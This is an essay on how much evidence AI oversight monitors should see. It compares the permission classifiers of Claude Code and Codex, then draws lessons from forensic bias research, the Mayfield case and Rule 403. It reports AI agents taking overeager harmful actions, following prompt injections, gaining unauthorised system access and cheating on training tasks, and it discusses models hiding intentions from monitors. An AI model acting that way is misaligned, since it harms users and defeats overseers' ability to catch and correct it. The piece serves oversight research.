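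Apollo then tried new attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of those it would previously have missed, and missed about 2% of those it would previously have caught. Across old and new attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic introduced rules about handling data at the same time as the facts, so this doesn't prove that the facts made the difference. Anthropic also doesn't report false-alarm rates from before and after the change, so part of the improvement may come from the classifier blocking more often in general.

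The current user guides list several sources of evidence besides messages and commands:

| Evidence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Whether the project has uncommitted changes | Claude Code checks for itself before a command that would discard them |
| Which servers, storage and services the user trusts | The user or an administrator writes a description |
| The project's standing instructions | A file called CLAUDE.md, which the agent also reads |
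| Notes on a tool's result | A script that the user sets up |

The check for uncommitted changes is the clearest example. The surrounding software runs this one check and passes the result to the classifier, which still doesn't read the agent's claims about the state of the project or the output of the agent's commands. A deletion that would be routine in a clean project can then look dangerous in one with a week of uncommitted work.

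How the classifier identifies public repositories is less clear. In August, Anthropic wrote that the classifier checks whether code is going to a public, private or trusted destination. Anthropic explains in its configuration guide that the classifier assumes a repository is private unless the address or something else it can read suggests otherwise. If the agent looks up whether the repository is public, the classifier doesn't receive the result, but it does receive messages from the user.

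It also isn't always clear who wrote the evidence. Claude Code can draft the description of trusted systems from the project's files and the commands it ran in recent sessions, and the user accepts or rejects the draft as a whole. A user who accepts it without much thought has approved evidence that Claude Code wrote.

A similar problem occurs when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so every task looks authorised. Claude Code's classifier therefore checks the task before the second agent starts and reviews that agent's full history of actions when it finishes.

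Evidence from the user can also go missing. If a user writes "don't push", meaning don't send changes to the server, the classifier blocks such commands until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent judges that the user's conditions have been met. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, so the restriction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session. The guide recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

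### What 1,053 testers noticed

Before making auto mode the default for most individual and team plans, Anthropic compared its classifier with human testers. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked the same commands in 937 (89%).

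| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

(The 137 and 110 are calculated from the totals Anthropic gives.) If a tester had also reviewed every command, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%, so the second review would have added almost nothing in this trial.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Anthropic didn't vary what a prompt showed, so these results are about the effect of the number of prompts, not the amount of evidence in each one. Testing the effect of more evidence would require showing some testers the command alone and others the command with, say, the agent's explanation or a list of the files the command would delete.

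Fatigue also can't explain most of the gap, since the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session. They were working in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, and some may not have known enough about the project to see the danger. Anthropic reports that real users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work. People do object when they see something they want to judge, although many of those rejections are probably about taste, not safety.

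The trial has no figures for how often the testers or the classifier blocked sound commands, so informedness can't be calculated for either. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, which it was about to turn on for most of its customers. The 75-percentage-point difference is too large to dismiss for that reason, but an independent trial on people's own projects might well find a smaller one.

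In its other comparison, Anthropic looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This result is easier to doubt because users chose the mode themselves and a model did the grading. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

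### OpenAI shows its reviewer more

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. When it wants to do something outside those limits, a second agent can review the request in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes what this reviewer sees, which includes both of the channels that Anthropic removed:

| Evidence | Claude Code's classifier | Codex's reviewer |
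|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups | The relevant ones |
| Tool results | No | The relevant ones |
| Prose the agent shows the user | No | Yes |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Further checks | Claude Code supplies some facts | The reviewer can look things up, but rarely does |

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases in three categories of attack, and 90.2% across all categories. Trębacz and colleagues think many of the additional misses were too minor to matter.

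The 90.3% can't be compared directly with the 83% that Anthropic's classifier caught, because OpenAI invented its overeager cases and Anthropic collected real ones. On Anthropic's synthetic test, the classifier caught 94.3%. Trębacz and colleagues give no results for a reviewer without prose or tool results, so their figures don't show which company made the better choice. They do show that a reviewer can read tool results and still reject most of the injected instructions in a test set, although OpenAI's red teams also found commands that the reviewer wrongly approved.

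The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. If the users were right, its false-alarm rate was about 0.9%. But some of its denials may have been correct, since Trębacz and colleagues list fatigue and lack of expertise among the reasons people approve commands they don't understand.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, running each ten times. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its reviewer. Without these safeguards, the success rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so nearly all of the difference came from the agents, not from the narrower evidence shown to auto mode's classifier. OpenAI had also released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the result.

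An OpenAI post about training a model to review code gives a clearer case of extra evidence helping. It reports that when the reviewer could search the whole repository and run the code, it found a larger share of the problems and its reports were correct more often. This evidence came from the code and the results of running it, so it did not depend on the human or AI programmer's account of the change.

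### Monitors that read the session afterwards

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that checking commands isn't enough. A model that hides its intentions could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where OpenAI's reviewer doesn't check its actions. Trębacz and colleagues therefore want other monitoring too, including of the model's reasoning. Anthropic says its classifier might stop a harmful command even if the reasoning hid the motive, and a monitor that reads the reasoning might detect a bad motive behind commands that look innocent.

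*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on ai.rud.is, describes two monitors inside Anthropic that read samples of what the company's models have done. One, based on Claude Opus 4.6, reads only what the model wrote. It covers every response with extended thinking from the common agent programs, and 5% of those from elsewhere that involve tools. The other, based on Opus 4.8, also reads the prompt. It covers 25% of consequential tool calls from the common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic that involves tools, and about 0.02% of the rest.

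Anthropic's first monitor thus covers more of the work than the second but sees less evidence about it. A monitor that isn't shown the prompt may lack information about what the user asked for, which was the weakness of the commands-only classifier. But even a perfect monitor can't flag a session it never receives. According to ai.rud.is, about half of the text from the common agent programs reaches the second monitor at some point.

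Anthropic recommends showing the monitor much more in tests of hacking ability. In July 2026, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests. The models had been working from the premise that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests they may have explained away signs that the internet was real. Anthropic now asks testers to monitor a model's thinking, actions and network activity as the test runs, and to tell the monitor what the exercise permits.

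The model's thinking might show that it has begun to doubt the premise, which its commands would not show. Reading the thinking might also persuade the monitor that the premise is true. The monitor can check the model's argument for the premise against the network record and the list of permitted targets.

Less information is public about other companies. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* covers monitors that read sessions after the fact. Its researchers knew of no companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI that had published anything about theirs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, studied monitoring at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Progress Report* (2026). It relied partly on information that the companies don't publish, so outsiders can't make the same comparison of what Google's or Meta's monitors see.

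### How flagged cases reach people

When Claude Code's classifier blocks a command, the agent normally tries another approach. Permission prompts resume only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, though the user can retry a blocked command by hand from a list of recent denials. Codex stops after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, and the agent can also stop earlier to ask.

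Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer route in four cases and asked the user in three. The user therefore hears about possible false alarms, but a dangerous action among the 713 would go ahead without anyone seeing it.

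Monitoring after the fact can produce far more flags than people can read. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports on Anthropic's search for models that had reached the open internet. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2% of the total. Anthropic investigated further using its own models and tools for examining models' internal workings.

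In a smaller review, people did make the final check. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the human participants had written and flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's teams accounted for 757, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The random sample was a sensible check on the decision to set the tests aside, but finding no such misuse in 30 conversations doesn't rule it out in several percent of the rest.

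Each step between the monitor and a person can lose real cases. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions, an automatic filter passes on 80% of those, and reviewers act on 80% of what they receive. The system then catches about 58% of harmful sessions. GovAI criticises Anthropic for publishing how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how many of those flags reach human reviewers. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every session that employees had independently flagged. GovAI considers this uninformative if employees notice only obvious cases.

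Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for faults in its models' training tasks, such as ways to pass a task by cheating. It found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now making flags harder to dismiss.

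## How forensic laboratories and courts withhold evidence

Forensic laboratories and courts have had much longer than AI companies to decide what information to withhold from people who evaluate evidence. A fingerprint examiner comparing a mark from a crime scene with a suspect's print might see more similarities after hearing that the suspect has confessed. A jury might give a defendant's criminal record more weight than it deserves. Laboratories mostly try to control what examiners learn and when, while judges in common-law countries such as the United States can keep evidence from the jury altogether.

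### Examiners who contradicted themselves

*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) tested whether background information could make fingerprint examiners reverse their own verdicts. The five examiners had an average of 17 years' experience and had agreed to be tested at an unannounced time in the next 12 months. For each of them, the researchers found a pair of prints in the archives that the examiner had declared a match in a real case in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the study, confirmed all five matches without any background information.

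A colleague then asked each examiner to look at the old pair and said these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched in its investigation of the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The examiners had unlimited time and were told to ignore the story. Only one called the prints a match again. Three called them a definite non-match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

Because only five examiners were tested, the share of all examiners who would change their verdict could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Dror and colleagues reply that even if they had tested 45 more and none had changed their verdict, roughly one in ten would still have been susceptible. That is a fair defence of the claim that the effect exists, but it doesn't help estimate how common the effect is.

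The study also had no control group of examiners who judged their old prints again without the story. Some examiners would have changed their minds anyway. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite a study in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached different conclusions about 10% of the time. At that rate, the chance that at least four of five examiners would change their conclusions is about 1 in 2,000, so ordinary inconsistency is an unlikely explanation unless these pairs were unusually hard.

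A bigger limitation is that the story, if true, would have settled the question, so an examiner who trusted the colleague had good reason to doubt the match. The experiment shows that most of these examiners didn't set the story aside when asked to, not that any stray detail can sway an expert. Because every pair really matched, the errors were missed matches, not the "erroneous identifications" in the paper's title. Slides on the US National Academies website answer complaints about the small sample and the odd story by citing a second experiment, by Dror and Charlton, with six examiners and more ordinary background information.

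Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, looked at a gang rape case in Georgia. One of the attackers had named other men as part of a plea bargain, and state law required other evidence to support his testimony. The sample contained DNA from several people. The analysts on the case, who had this background, concluded that one suspect could not be excluded as a contributor. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts at a government laboratory, with the technical details but without the story. Twelve excluded the suspect, four found the data inconclusive, and one agreed with the original conclusion. (A later passage in the paper gives 14 exclusions, but only 12 fits the total.)

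This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because it compares the verdicts of 17 analysts who didn't know the story with a single conclusion from the original analysts, who did, in one case. The 17 disagreed among themselves even though they followed the same guidelines, so the original analysts might have reached their minority view without knowing the story. To distinguish bias from ordinary disagreement, the researchers would have had to give the story to a random half of the analysts. The study also can't show which verdict was right, because no one knows whether the suspect's DNA was in the sample.

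The study is better evidence that analysts disagree about mixtures. Dror and Hampikian also describe work by John Butler of NIST, the US standards institute, who sent identical mixture data to many laboratories. The laboratories calculated figures for the same profile that ranged from 1 in 434,600 to 1 in 1.18 quadrillion.

### The Mayfield case

The Madrid error behind the fingerprint experiment was a real case from 2004, in which the FBI wrongly matched a print from a plastic bag to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon. *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest* (Ryan, 2006) reports that the FBI arrested him on May 6 and held him for two weeks, until Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General published its inquiry in 2006 as *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case*.

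When the laboratory made the identification on March 19, its records showed Mayfield's name, an arrest and the fact that the military had taken his fingerprints, but not his religion or his work. Mayfield was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist, but *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, the inquiry's chapter on causes, doesn't support blaming the original error on this background.

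Mayfield's misidentification began with a computer search of a database that held the prints of more than 47 million people. Such a search returns the prints most like the one from the crime scene, so if it misses the right person, it still returns the people whose prints an examiner is most likely to mistake for that person's. Up to ten details of Mayfield's print resembled those of the Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, in position and in the number of ridges between them. One expert told the inquiry that he had come across 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one involved candidates from computer searches. He didn't say what share of all comparisons began with a computer search, so his figures alone can't show how risky the searches are.

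Mayfield's print then changed how the examiner read the mark from the bag. He had marked seven details for the computer search. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed the type or position of five of them to fit it better. Daoud's print later showed that four of those five original readings had been right. The examiner also charted 15 similarities between the mark and Mayfield's print, including five details that Daoud's finger didn't have. The inquiry calls this circular reasoning. The examiner needed Mayfield's print for the comparison, but seeing it made his reading of the mark less accurate.

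The examiners also explained away differences. The upper left of the mark didn't match Mayfield's print at all, so they attributed it to a separate touch, although its ridges seemed continuous with the rest of the mark. Each explanation was plausible, but the inquiry concluded that together they required too many coincidences.

An international panel of fingerprint experts had also blamed the pressure of a famous case and the fact that the examiners who checked the match knew their colleague's conclusion. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found too little evidence for either cause. The first examiner had run searches on seven other prints from the case without declaring a match, and an outside expert appointed by the court also wrongly identified Mayfield. But the head of the unit admitted that respect for his two colleagues had biased his review.

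When Spanish police disputed the match in April, the examiners knew about Mayfield's religion and his client. The inquiry concluded that this knowledge likely contributed to their failure to reconsider, but it gave more weight to the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's confidence in its own examiners.

### Sequential unmasking

Hiding Mayfield's background would not have prevented the original error, and a laboratory can't hide the suspect's print from the person who has to compare it. It can delay it, though. In 2008, Krane and colleagues proposed a procedure called sequential unmasking, in which the examiner analyses the crime-scene evidence before seeing anything from the suspect. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a stricter version, linear sequential unmasking:

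1. The examiner studies the evidence from the crime scene alone and records what it shows.
2. The examiner records how confident they are in each judgment, for example with green for certain, yellow for less certain and red for questionable.
3. Only then does the examiner see the reference material, such as the suspect's print, and make the comparison.
4. The examiner logs every change to the original analysis, within limits set beforehand.

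The 2008 version allowed any number of changes if the examiner documented them. The 2015 letter objects that documentation makes a biased change visible but does not prevent it. It suggests several limits, such as a maximum number of changes or a rule that examiners may add to their first analysis but not delete from it. The limits could also depend on how confident the examiner recorded being. Examiners could revise tentative judgments fairly freely, but a change to a confident one would need a blind review by a second examiner, or the laboratory could forbid it.

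In the Mayfield case, a rule that allowed additions would have let through the five details that Daoud's finger didn't have, since the examiner seems to have added them after seeing Mayfield's print. A ban on all changes would have blocked the four bad revisions, but also a fifth that, according to the inquiry's table, corrected a detail's type. A rule based on confidence looks like the best compromise, but nobody recorded how confident the examiner had been. Under any of these rules, he would still have seen ten real resemblances. The FBI laboratory adopted a more linear procedure, which a study cited in *Biased and Biasing* describes as partly a response to the inquiry.

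In 2021, Dror and Kukucka published an expanded version that also covers decisions with no suspect's sample to compare, such as the cause of a death. Examiners still begin with the evidence itself, and the order of everything else depends on three criteria:

| Criterion | What it asks | What comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Biasing power | How strongly could this sway the examiner? | The least biasing |
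| Objectivity | How much does it depend on somebody's interpretation? | The most objective |
| Relevance | How much does it bear on the question? | The most relevant |

In an example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a pathologist examines the body before learning anything else about the death. *Biased and Biasing* suggests that a detective should watch camera recordings before reading what eyewitnesses said.

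The criteria can conflict. A relative's account of how someone died may be both very relevant to a pathologist and very biasing. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) turned the method into a worksheet, which is available from CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics. Analysts list each piece of information and when they considered it, then rate it on the three criteria. But an analyst who knows enough about a piece of information to rate it may already be biased by it, so it would be safer for a colleague to do the rating.

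### What an examiner needs to know

Sequencing deals with evidence that the examiner must see eventually. For everything else, the US National Commission on Forensic Science took the position in 2015 that an examiner "should rely solely on task-relevant information". In Kaye (2015), *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests*, the legal scholar David Kaye discusses the test in terms of conditional independence. Let $E$ be what the examiner observes in the two prints, $H$ the hypothesis that they came from the same finger, and $C$ some other information. Then $C$ is irrelevant to the task if

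$$P(E \mid H, C) = P(E \mid H) \quad\text{and}\quad P(E \mid \text{not } H, C) = P(E \mid \text{not } H)$$

A confession makes it more likely that the suspect left the print, but it is irrelevant to the comparison because it doesn't change how similar two prints from the same finger, or from different fingers, usually look. The surface that carried the print is relevant because soft plastic can distort the ridges.

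Knowing about a confession could make an examiner's conclusion more accurate, as the theorem on free evidence implies for an ideal judge. Kaye accepts that biasing information might improve accuracy in theory, but argues that the examiner should report how strong the scientific evidence is and leave the question of who made the print to a judge or jury, who will hear everything.

Some invented numbers show what can go wrong when an examiner knows about other evidence. Suppose the odds that a suspect left a print are 1 to 100 before any evidence. The similarity of the prints is 50 times as likely if he left it as if he didn't, and his confession is 10 times as likely. If the two are independent, the correct odds are 5 to 1, or 83%. But suppose the examiner has heard about the confession and lets it strengthen the report, so that the jury hears a figure of 500 instead of 50. The jurors then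 factor in the confession themselves and arrive at 50 to 1, or 98%, without knowing that they have counted it twice. Withholding the confession from the examiner prevents this error, even if knowing about it would have made the examiner right more often.

Kaye adds that it is hard to find out whether a forensic method works when examiners have other information about the case. In one study, hair examiners' conclusions agreed with DNA tests often enough to suggest that comparing hairs has some value. But these examiners had such information, so it is unclear how much of their success came from the hairs. Lie detector studies have the same weakness if the person who reads the charts has also watched the suspect.

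The Commission received seven public comments on its draft. Its responses, in the National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, show that most of the disputes were about practice:

| Objection | Response |
|---|---|
| The rule should cover only work that traces evidence to one source, not work that classifies it | Context can bias classification too, as a study of skeletal remains found |
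| A small laboratory may not have a spare person to act as case manager, who knows the whole case and passes on only what the analyst needs | Case managers are only one option |
| Electronic file systems may defeat the arrangement | Laboratories can and should change the software |
| Analysts may need to ask a detective which items to test first | A case manager can handle this, or the laboratory can shield the analyst in another way |
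| Scientists often have a task, such as extracting a DNA profile, not a proposition to test | The document already defines what it means by a proposition |

The document didn't require case managers, but that reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a small laboratory still needs some way to keep information from analysts who may also take calls from detectives.

Kaye also notes that the Commission took no view on information that is slightly relevant but very biasing, and thinks standard-setting bodies should deal with such cases if they arise. The 2015 letter on sequential unmasking suggests that such cases do arise. For example, the words of a handwritten note may reveal the type of crime, and the analyst can't study the handwriting without seeing them.

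### Evidence that the procedures help

The experimental evidence on bias is much better developed than the evidence that these remedies make verdicts more accurate. *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* describes the expanded method as based on "empirically verified principles", which is a weaker claim than saying that examiners who follow it make fewer mistakes. The 2015 letter cites an FBI study in which an examiner who made a wrong identification had made substantial revisions after seeing the reference print. This fits the Mayfield case and is a good reason to log revisions, but it doesn't show what happens if a laboratory restricts them.

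A more recent experiment comes closer, because its participants received random information and the researchers knew the right answers. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people compared a criminal's face with three possible matches, all innocent. They more often picked whichever person had supposedly committed similar crimes before. In that test, 57% of people picked somebody. In a second test, which showed a random score from the software with each face, 74% did. Those percentages don't measure the effect of the information, since some people would have picked a face without it.

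Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not show whether examiners benefit from ignoring background that has some connection with the truth, as real background often does. The story about Madrid was false and the criminal records were random, so anyone who ignored them could only benefit. A trial that could settle the question would use real case files with known answers, include matching and non-matching prints, and randomly assign examiners to see the background first, last or never. It would also have to count "inconclusive" verdicts, because a cautious examiner can avoid errors by refusing to decide.

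### Rule 403 and its balancing test

A court has a harder problem than a laboratory, because it can't tell jurors to leave the final conclusion to somebody else. Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 403, the judge may exclude relevant evidence if certain dangers "substantially" outweigh its probative value (its value as proof). Justia's *Rule 403* lists these dangers as unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury, undue delay, wasting time and needless repetition. The word "substantially" favours admission, so the jury gets the evidence if its value and the danger are about equal.

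Evidence is unfairly prejudicial when jurors may not assess it rationally, or when it invites them to decide for an improper reason. Jurors who learn of a defendant's old crime, for instance, might convict to punish that crime. Hurting one side's case is not enough to make evidence unfairly prejudicial. The legal text *§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"* points out that a court that excluded everything damaging would exclude confessions first, though they are often the best evidence it has. Repetition and confusion are different dangers, closer to overload than to undue trust.

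In notes reproduced in *Rule 403*, the committee that drafted the rule also told judges to consider less drastic remedies. These include other ways to prove the same fact and limiting instructions, in which the judge tells jurors to use evidence for one purpose but not another. The fingerprint experiment gives some reason to doubt such instructions, since four of five professionals changed their verdicts even though a colleague had told them to ignore the story. Jurors have less practice at ignoring information, but they hear the instruction from a judge in a formal setting.

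### The case for admitting everything

Jeremy Bentham argued in an 1827 treatise that excluding evidence made juries decide worse. The economist Gordon Tullock agreed in 1996 that a fact-finder who "simply ignores certain parts of the valid evidence" will make more errors. They are right about an ideal judge. Legal systems in continental Europe generally don't try to improve accuracy by excluding useful evidence, which at least shows that a court can work without the practice.

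The usual defence of excluding evidence is that juries misjudge some kinds of it. Lester, Persico and Visschers (2012), in *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials*, find this unsatisfactory because, once we assume that jurors reason badly, it is hard to say which evidence is more informative for them or to tell reasonable persuasion from bias. In their own defence of exclusion, jurors can be perfectly rational but find it tiring to examine evidence.

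In their example, a juror must decide whether a car was going faster than 50 miles per hour. Any speed from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and the juror loses 100 points for a wrong verdict. An easy piece of evidence takes 5 points of effort and shows whether the speed was between 0 and 20. A difficult one takes 35 points and shows whether it was between 10 and 50.

| What the juror examines | Wrong verdicts | Effort | Juror's expected loss |
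|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| Easy evidence | 30% | 5 | 35 |
| Difficult evidence | 10% | 35 | 45 |
| Both | 0% | 40 | 40 |

Society cares only about the verdict and would like the juror to examine both the easy and the difficult evidence. But the juror prefers to examine only the easy evidence, and is then wrong 30% of the time. If the judge excludes the easy evidence, the juror would rather examine the difficult evidence than none, and the error rate falls to 10%.

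A less informative version of the easy evidence would have been better still. If it showed only whether the speed was below 10, the juror would be uncertain enough to find both pieces worth examining, and the verdict would always be right. Jurors who are better at interpreting evidence can reach worse verdicts because they stop examining it sooner.

Lipnowski and colleagues found no benefit from withholding evidence in a choice between two possibilities, but they assumed a reader who could skip any part of the material without effort. Lester and colleagues assumed that a juror must examine each piece of evidence in full or not at all, which is probably closer to hearing a witness or working through a set of accounts.

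In the model, excluding evidence can't help if each piece makes the others more useful and examining one doesn't make it more tiring to examine another. A key found on the defendant means more once the jurors know which door it opens. Exclusion may help when one piece can substitute for another. A toll record and a parking ticket might both show that someone was in New York, so a juror who has examined one has less reason to examine the other. Lester and colleagues expect this to be common in trials where two sides tell competing stories. Whether to exclude a piece depends on all the other evidence, so they favour giving judges discretion, as Rule 403 does, rather than imposing fixed bans.

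The model doesn't fully answer Bentham. It assumes that the judge knows how informative and how tiring each piece of evidence will be before anyone examines it. A judge who gets this wrong could remove the only evidence the juror would have used. If the juror had been willing to examine only the easy evidence, excluding it would have raised the error rate from 30% to 50%. Lester and colleagues support their assumption about effort with psychological research, but they derive the benefit of exclusion mathematically rather than by comparing real verdicts.

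Some defences of excluding evidence apply even when jurors aren't tired. *Statistical evidence and the problem of robust litigation* considers a litigant who knows more than the court and chooses which documents to disclose. If what the litigant privately knows matters much more than what a document seems to show, the document can mislead a court that doesn't reason correctly about why it was disclosed. A rule against such evidence can then be justified. Lester and colleagues describe the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's argument against using a defendant's character as evidence. He argues that the law deters crime best if punishment depends on things a person can still change by behaving well, and a bad reputation is not one of them. This argument would justify excluding character evidence even if jurors weighed it perfectly, so it is compatible with Bentham's view about accuracy.

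## How to decide which evidence an overseer should see

The operator of an AI monitor can see how a piece of evidence affects its verdict by giving it the same case with and without that evidence. A judge can't run this comparison with jurors, so a judge who excludes evidence has to guess how they would have used it. Before running the comparison, it helps to know how well any monitor could do with the evidence, which Xu has a way to calculate.

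### The most that one record allows

Xu's monitors check for leaks between customers of a shared AI service. A customer asks the assistant for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant gives either the right one or another customer's. The monitor reads only that exchange, so if the leaked address looks like any other, the monitor has no way to tell a leak from a correct reply.

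Let $P_0$ be the distribution of records from sound runs and $P_1$ the distribution from flawed ones. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of records. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap. A monitor flags some set of records $A$, so its informedness is $P_1(A) - P_0(A)$, which cannot exceed TV. Balanced accuracy is half of one plus informedness, so

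$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{TV}$$

Suppose half of all leaks put a blood type where the address should be and the other half look normal. The total variation distance is then 0.5, so no monitor can score above 75%.

As Blackwell's result implies, an extra evidence channel cannot lower this ceiling, so if a monitor does worse with more evidence, the cause must lie in what it knows or how it uses the record. Xu splits the shortfall from a perfect score accordingly:

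$$1 - \text{BA} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{TV})}_{\text{the record cannot show it}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{TV} - \text{TV}_H)}_{\text{the monitor does not know it}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \text{TV}_H) - \text{BA}}_{\text{the monitor fails to use it}}$$

BA is the monitor's balanced accuracy, and $\text{TV}_H$ is the highest informedness that any monitor with the same background knowledge could reach. Anwar and colleagues divide a monitor's error in a similar way.

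Xu built three tests that isolate the three parts. The table gives the average shortfall of the language-model monitors in percentage points.

| What a leak looks like | Record cannot show it | Monitor does not know it | Monitor fails to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another equally plausible value, chosen by coin toss | 50 | 0 | About 0 |
| One particular value, which only the test's designer could recognise | 0 | 50 | About 0 |
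| The wrong kind of value, such as a blood type for an address | 0 | 0 | 39 |

The remedy is different in each case. A monitor in the first test needs more evidence, and one in the second needs background facts. In the third, the monitors had the evidence and surely had enough background knowledge to tell what an address looks like. Adding one sentence about the type of value raised their average to 83.8%. The same sentence made no difference in the coin-toss test, where no instruction could have helped. Xu can't explain the remaining 16 points, so some of them may come from a lack of ability.

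Monitors can also fail to make full use of new evidence without instructions. Xu ran the request a second time with the other customer's data changed, so that a leak would change the reply. Monitors that received both runs averaged 65.8%, and 90.0% when they also had a rule for comparing them. Monitors that received only the rule and an instruction to imagine the second run averaged 50.4%. An operator who tests a channel without telling the monitor how to use it may reject a useful one.

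### When to watch another channel

A reply can differ between two runs for harmless reasons, and a leak can appear in several channels, such as the address itself or a detail mentioned in passing. A monitor that compares more channels can find more leaks, but it will also find more harmless differences. Xu derives a rule for when another channel is worth watching.

Suppose the monitor blocks a reply if any watched channel differs between the runs. Let $P$ be the chance that a leak, if there is one, is in a watched channel, and $\beta$ the chance that every watched channel stays free of harmless differences. A sound reply gets through only if they all stay quiet, so the false-alarm rate is $1 - \beta$. A leak gets through only if it is somewhere else and the watched channels all stay quiet, so the catch rate is $1 - (1-P)\beta$. Subtracting one from the other gives

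$$J = P\beta$$

Now add channel $j$, which holds the leak with probability $p$ and varies harmlessly with probability $q$. Informedness becomes $(P + p)(1 - q)\beta$, which is higher than before exactly when

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{q} > P$$

For example, take $P = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $p = 0.2$:

| Channels watched | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original ones | 64% | 10% | 0.77 |
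| Plus a steady channel ($q = 0.1$) | 84% | 19% | 0.82 |
| Plus a noisy channel ($q = 0.3$) | 87% | 37% | 0.75 |

The break-even point is $q = 0.25$. The noisy channel gives the highest catch rate of the three, partly because a monitor that blocks more replies also blocks more leaks by accident.

The rule gives equal weight to the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, which suits few real systems. If 1% of replies contain a leak, watching the steady channel prevents about 20 misses in 10,000 replies but adds 891 false alarms, so it is worth watching only if a missed leak is at least 45 times as bad as a false alarm.

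Xu also assumes that each leak appears in just one channel, that it always makes that channel differ, and that harmless differences occur independently. If one change of wording altered several channels at once, showing the overseer another of those channels would add fewer false alarms than the formula predicts. The operator must also be able to repeat the request, and the system must not behave differently when someone is testing it. Repeatedly adding whichever channel looks best usually finds the best set (it did in 96% of Xu's random examples).

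In Xu's experiment, monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of the leaks in that detail but 1.4% of the leaks in a detail mentioned in passing. Monitors told to block on any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks in the passing detail, but they also flagged 75.7% of sound replies. Under the formula, they should have flagged every sound reply, but some models did not follow such a crude rule. A better solution is to make the channels less noisy, for instance by comparing a field's meaning rather than its wording.

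### Questions to ask about each channel

Most overseers read prose, logs and pictures, and no formula describes their verdicts. An operator can still narrow down the evidence before testing anything by asking who wrote it, whether anyone can check it, whether it bears on the question, and how much effort it takes to read.

The operator should know which material the agent wrote, but should be careful about telling the monitor. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that AI judges preferred the same text when it was labeled as human-written, and preferred text attributed to a language model over text of unknown origin. A label such as "written by the agent" might therefore affect the monitor's verdict as well as show it what to verify, so the operator should test the label's effect separately.

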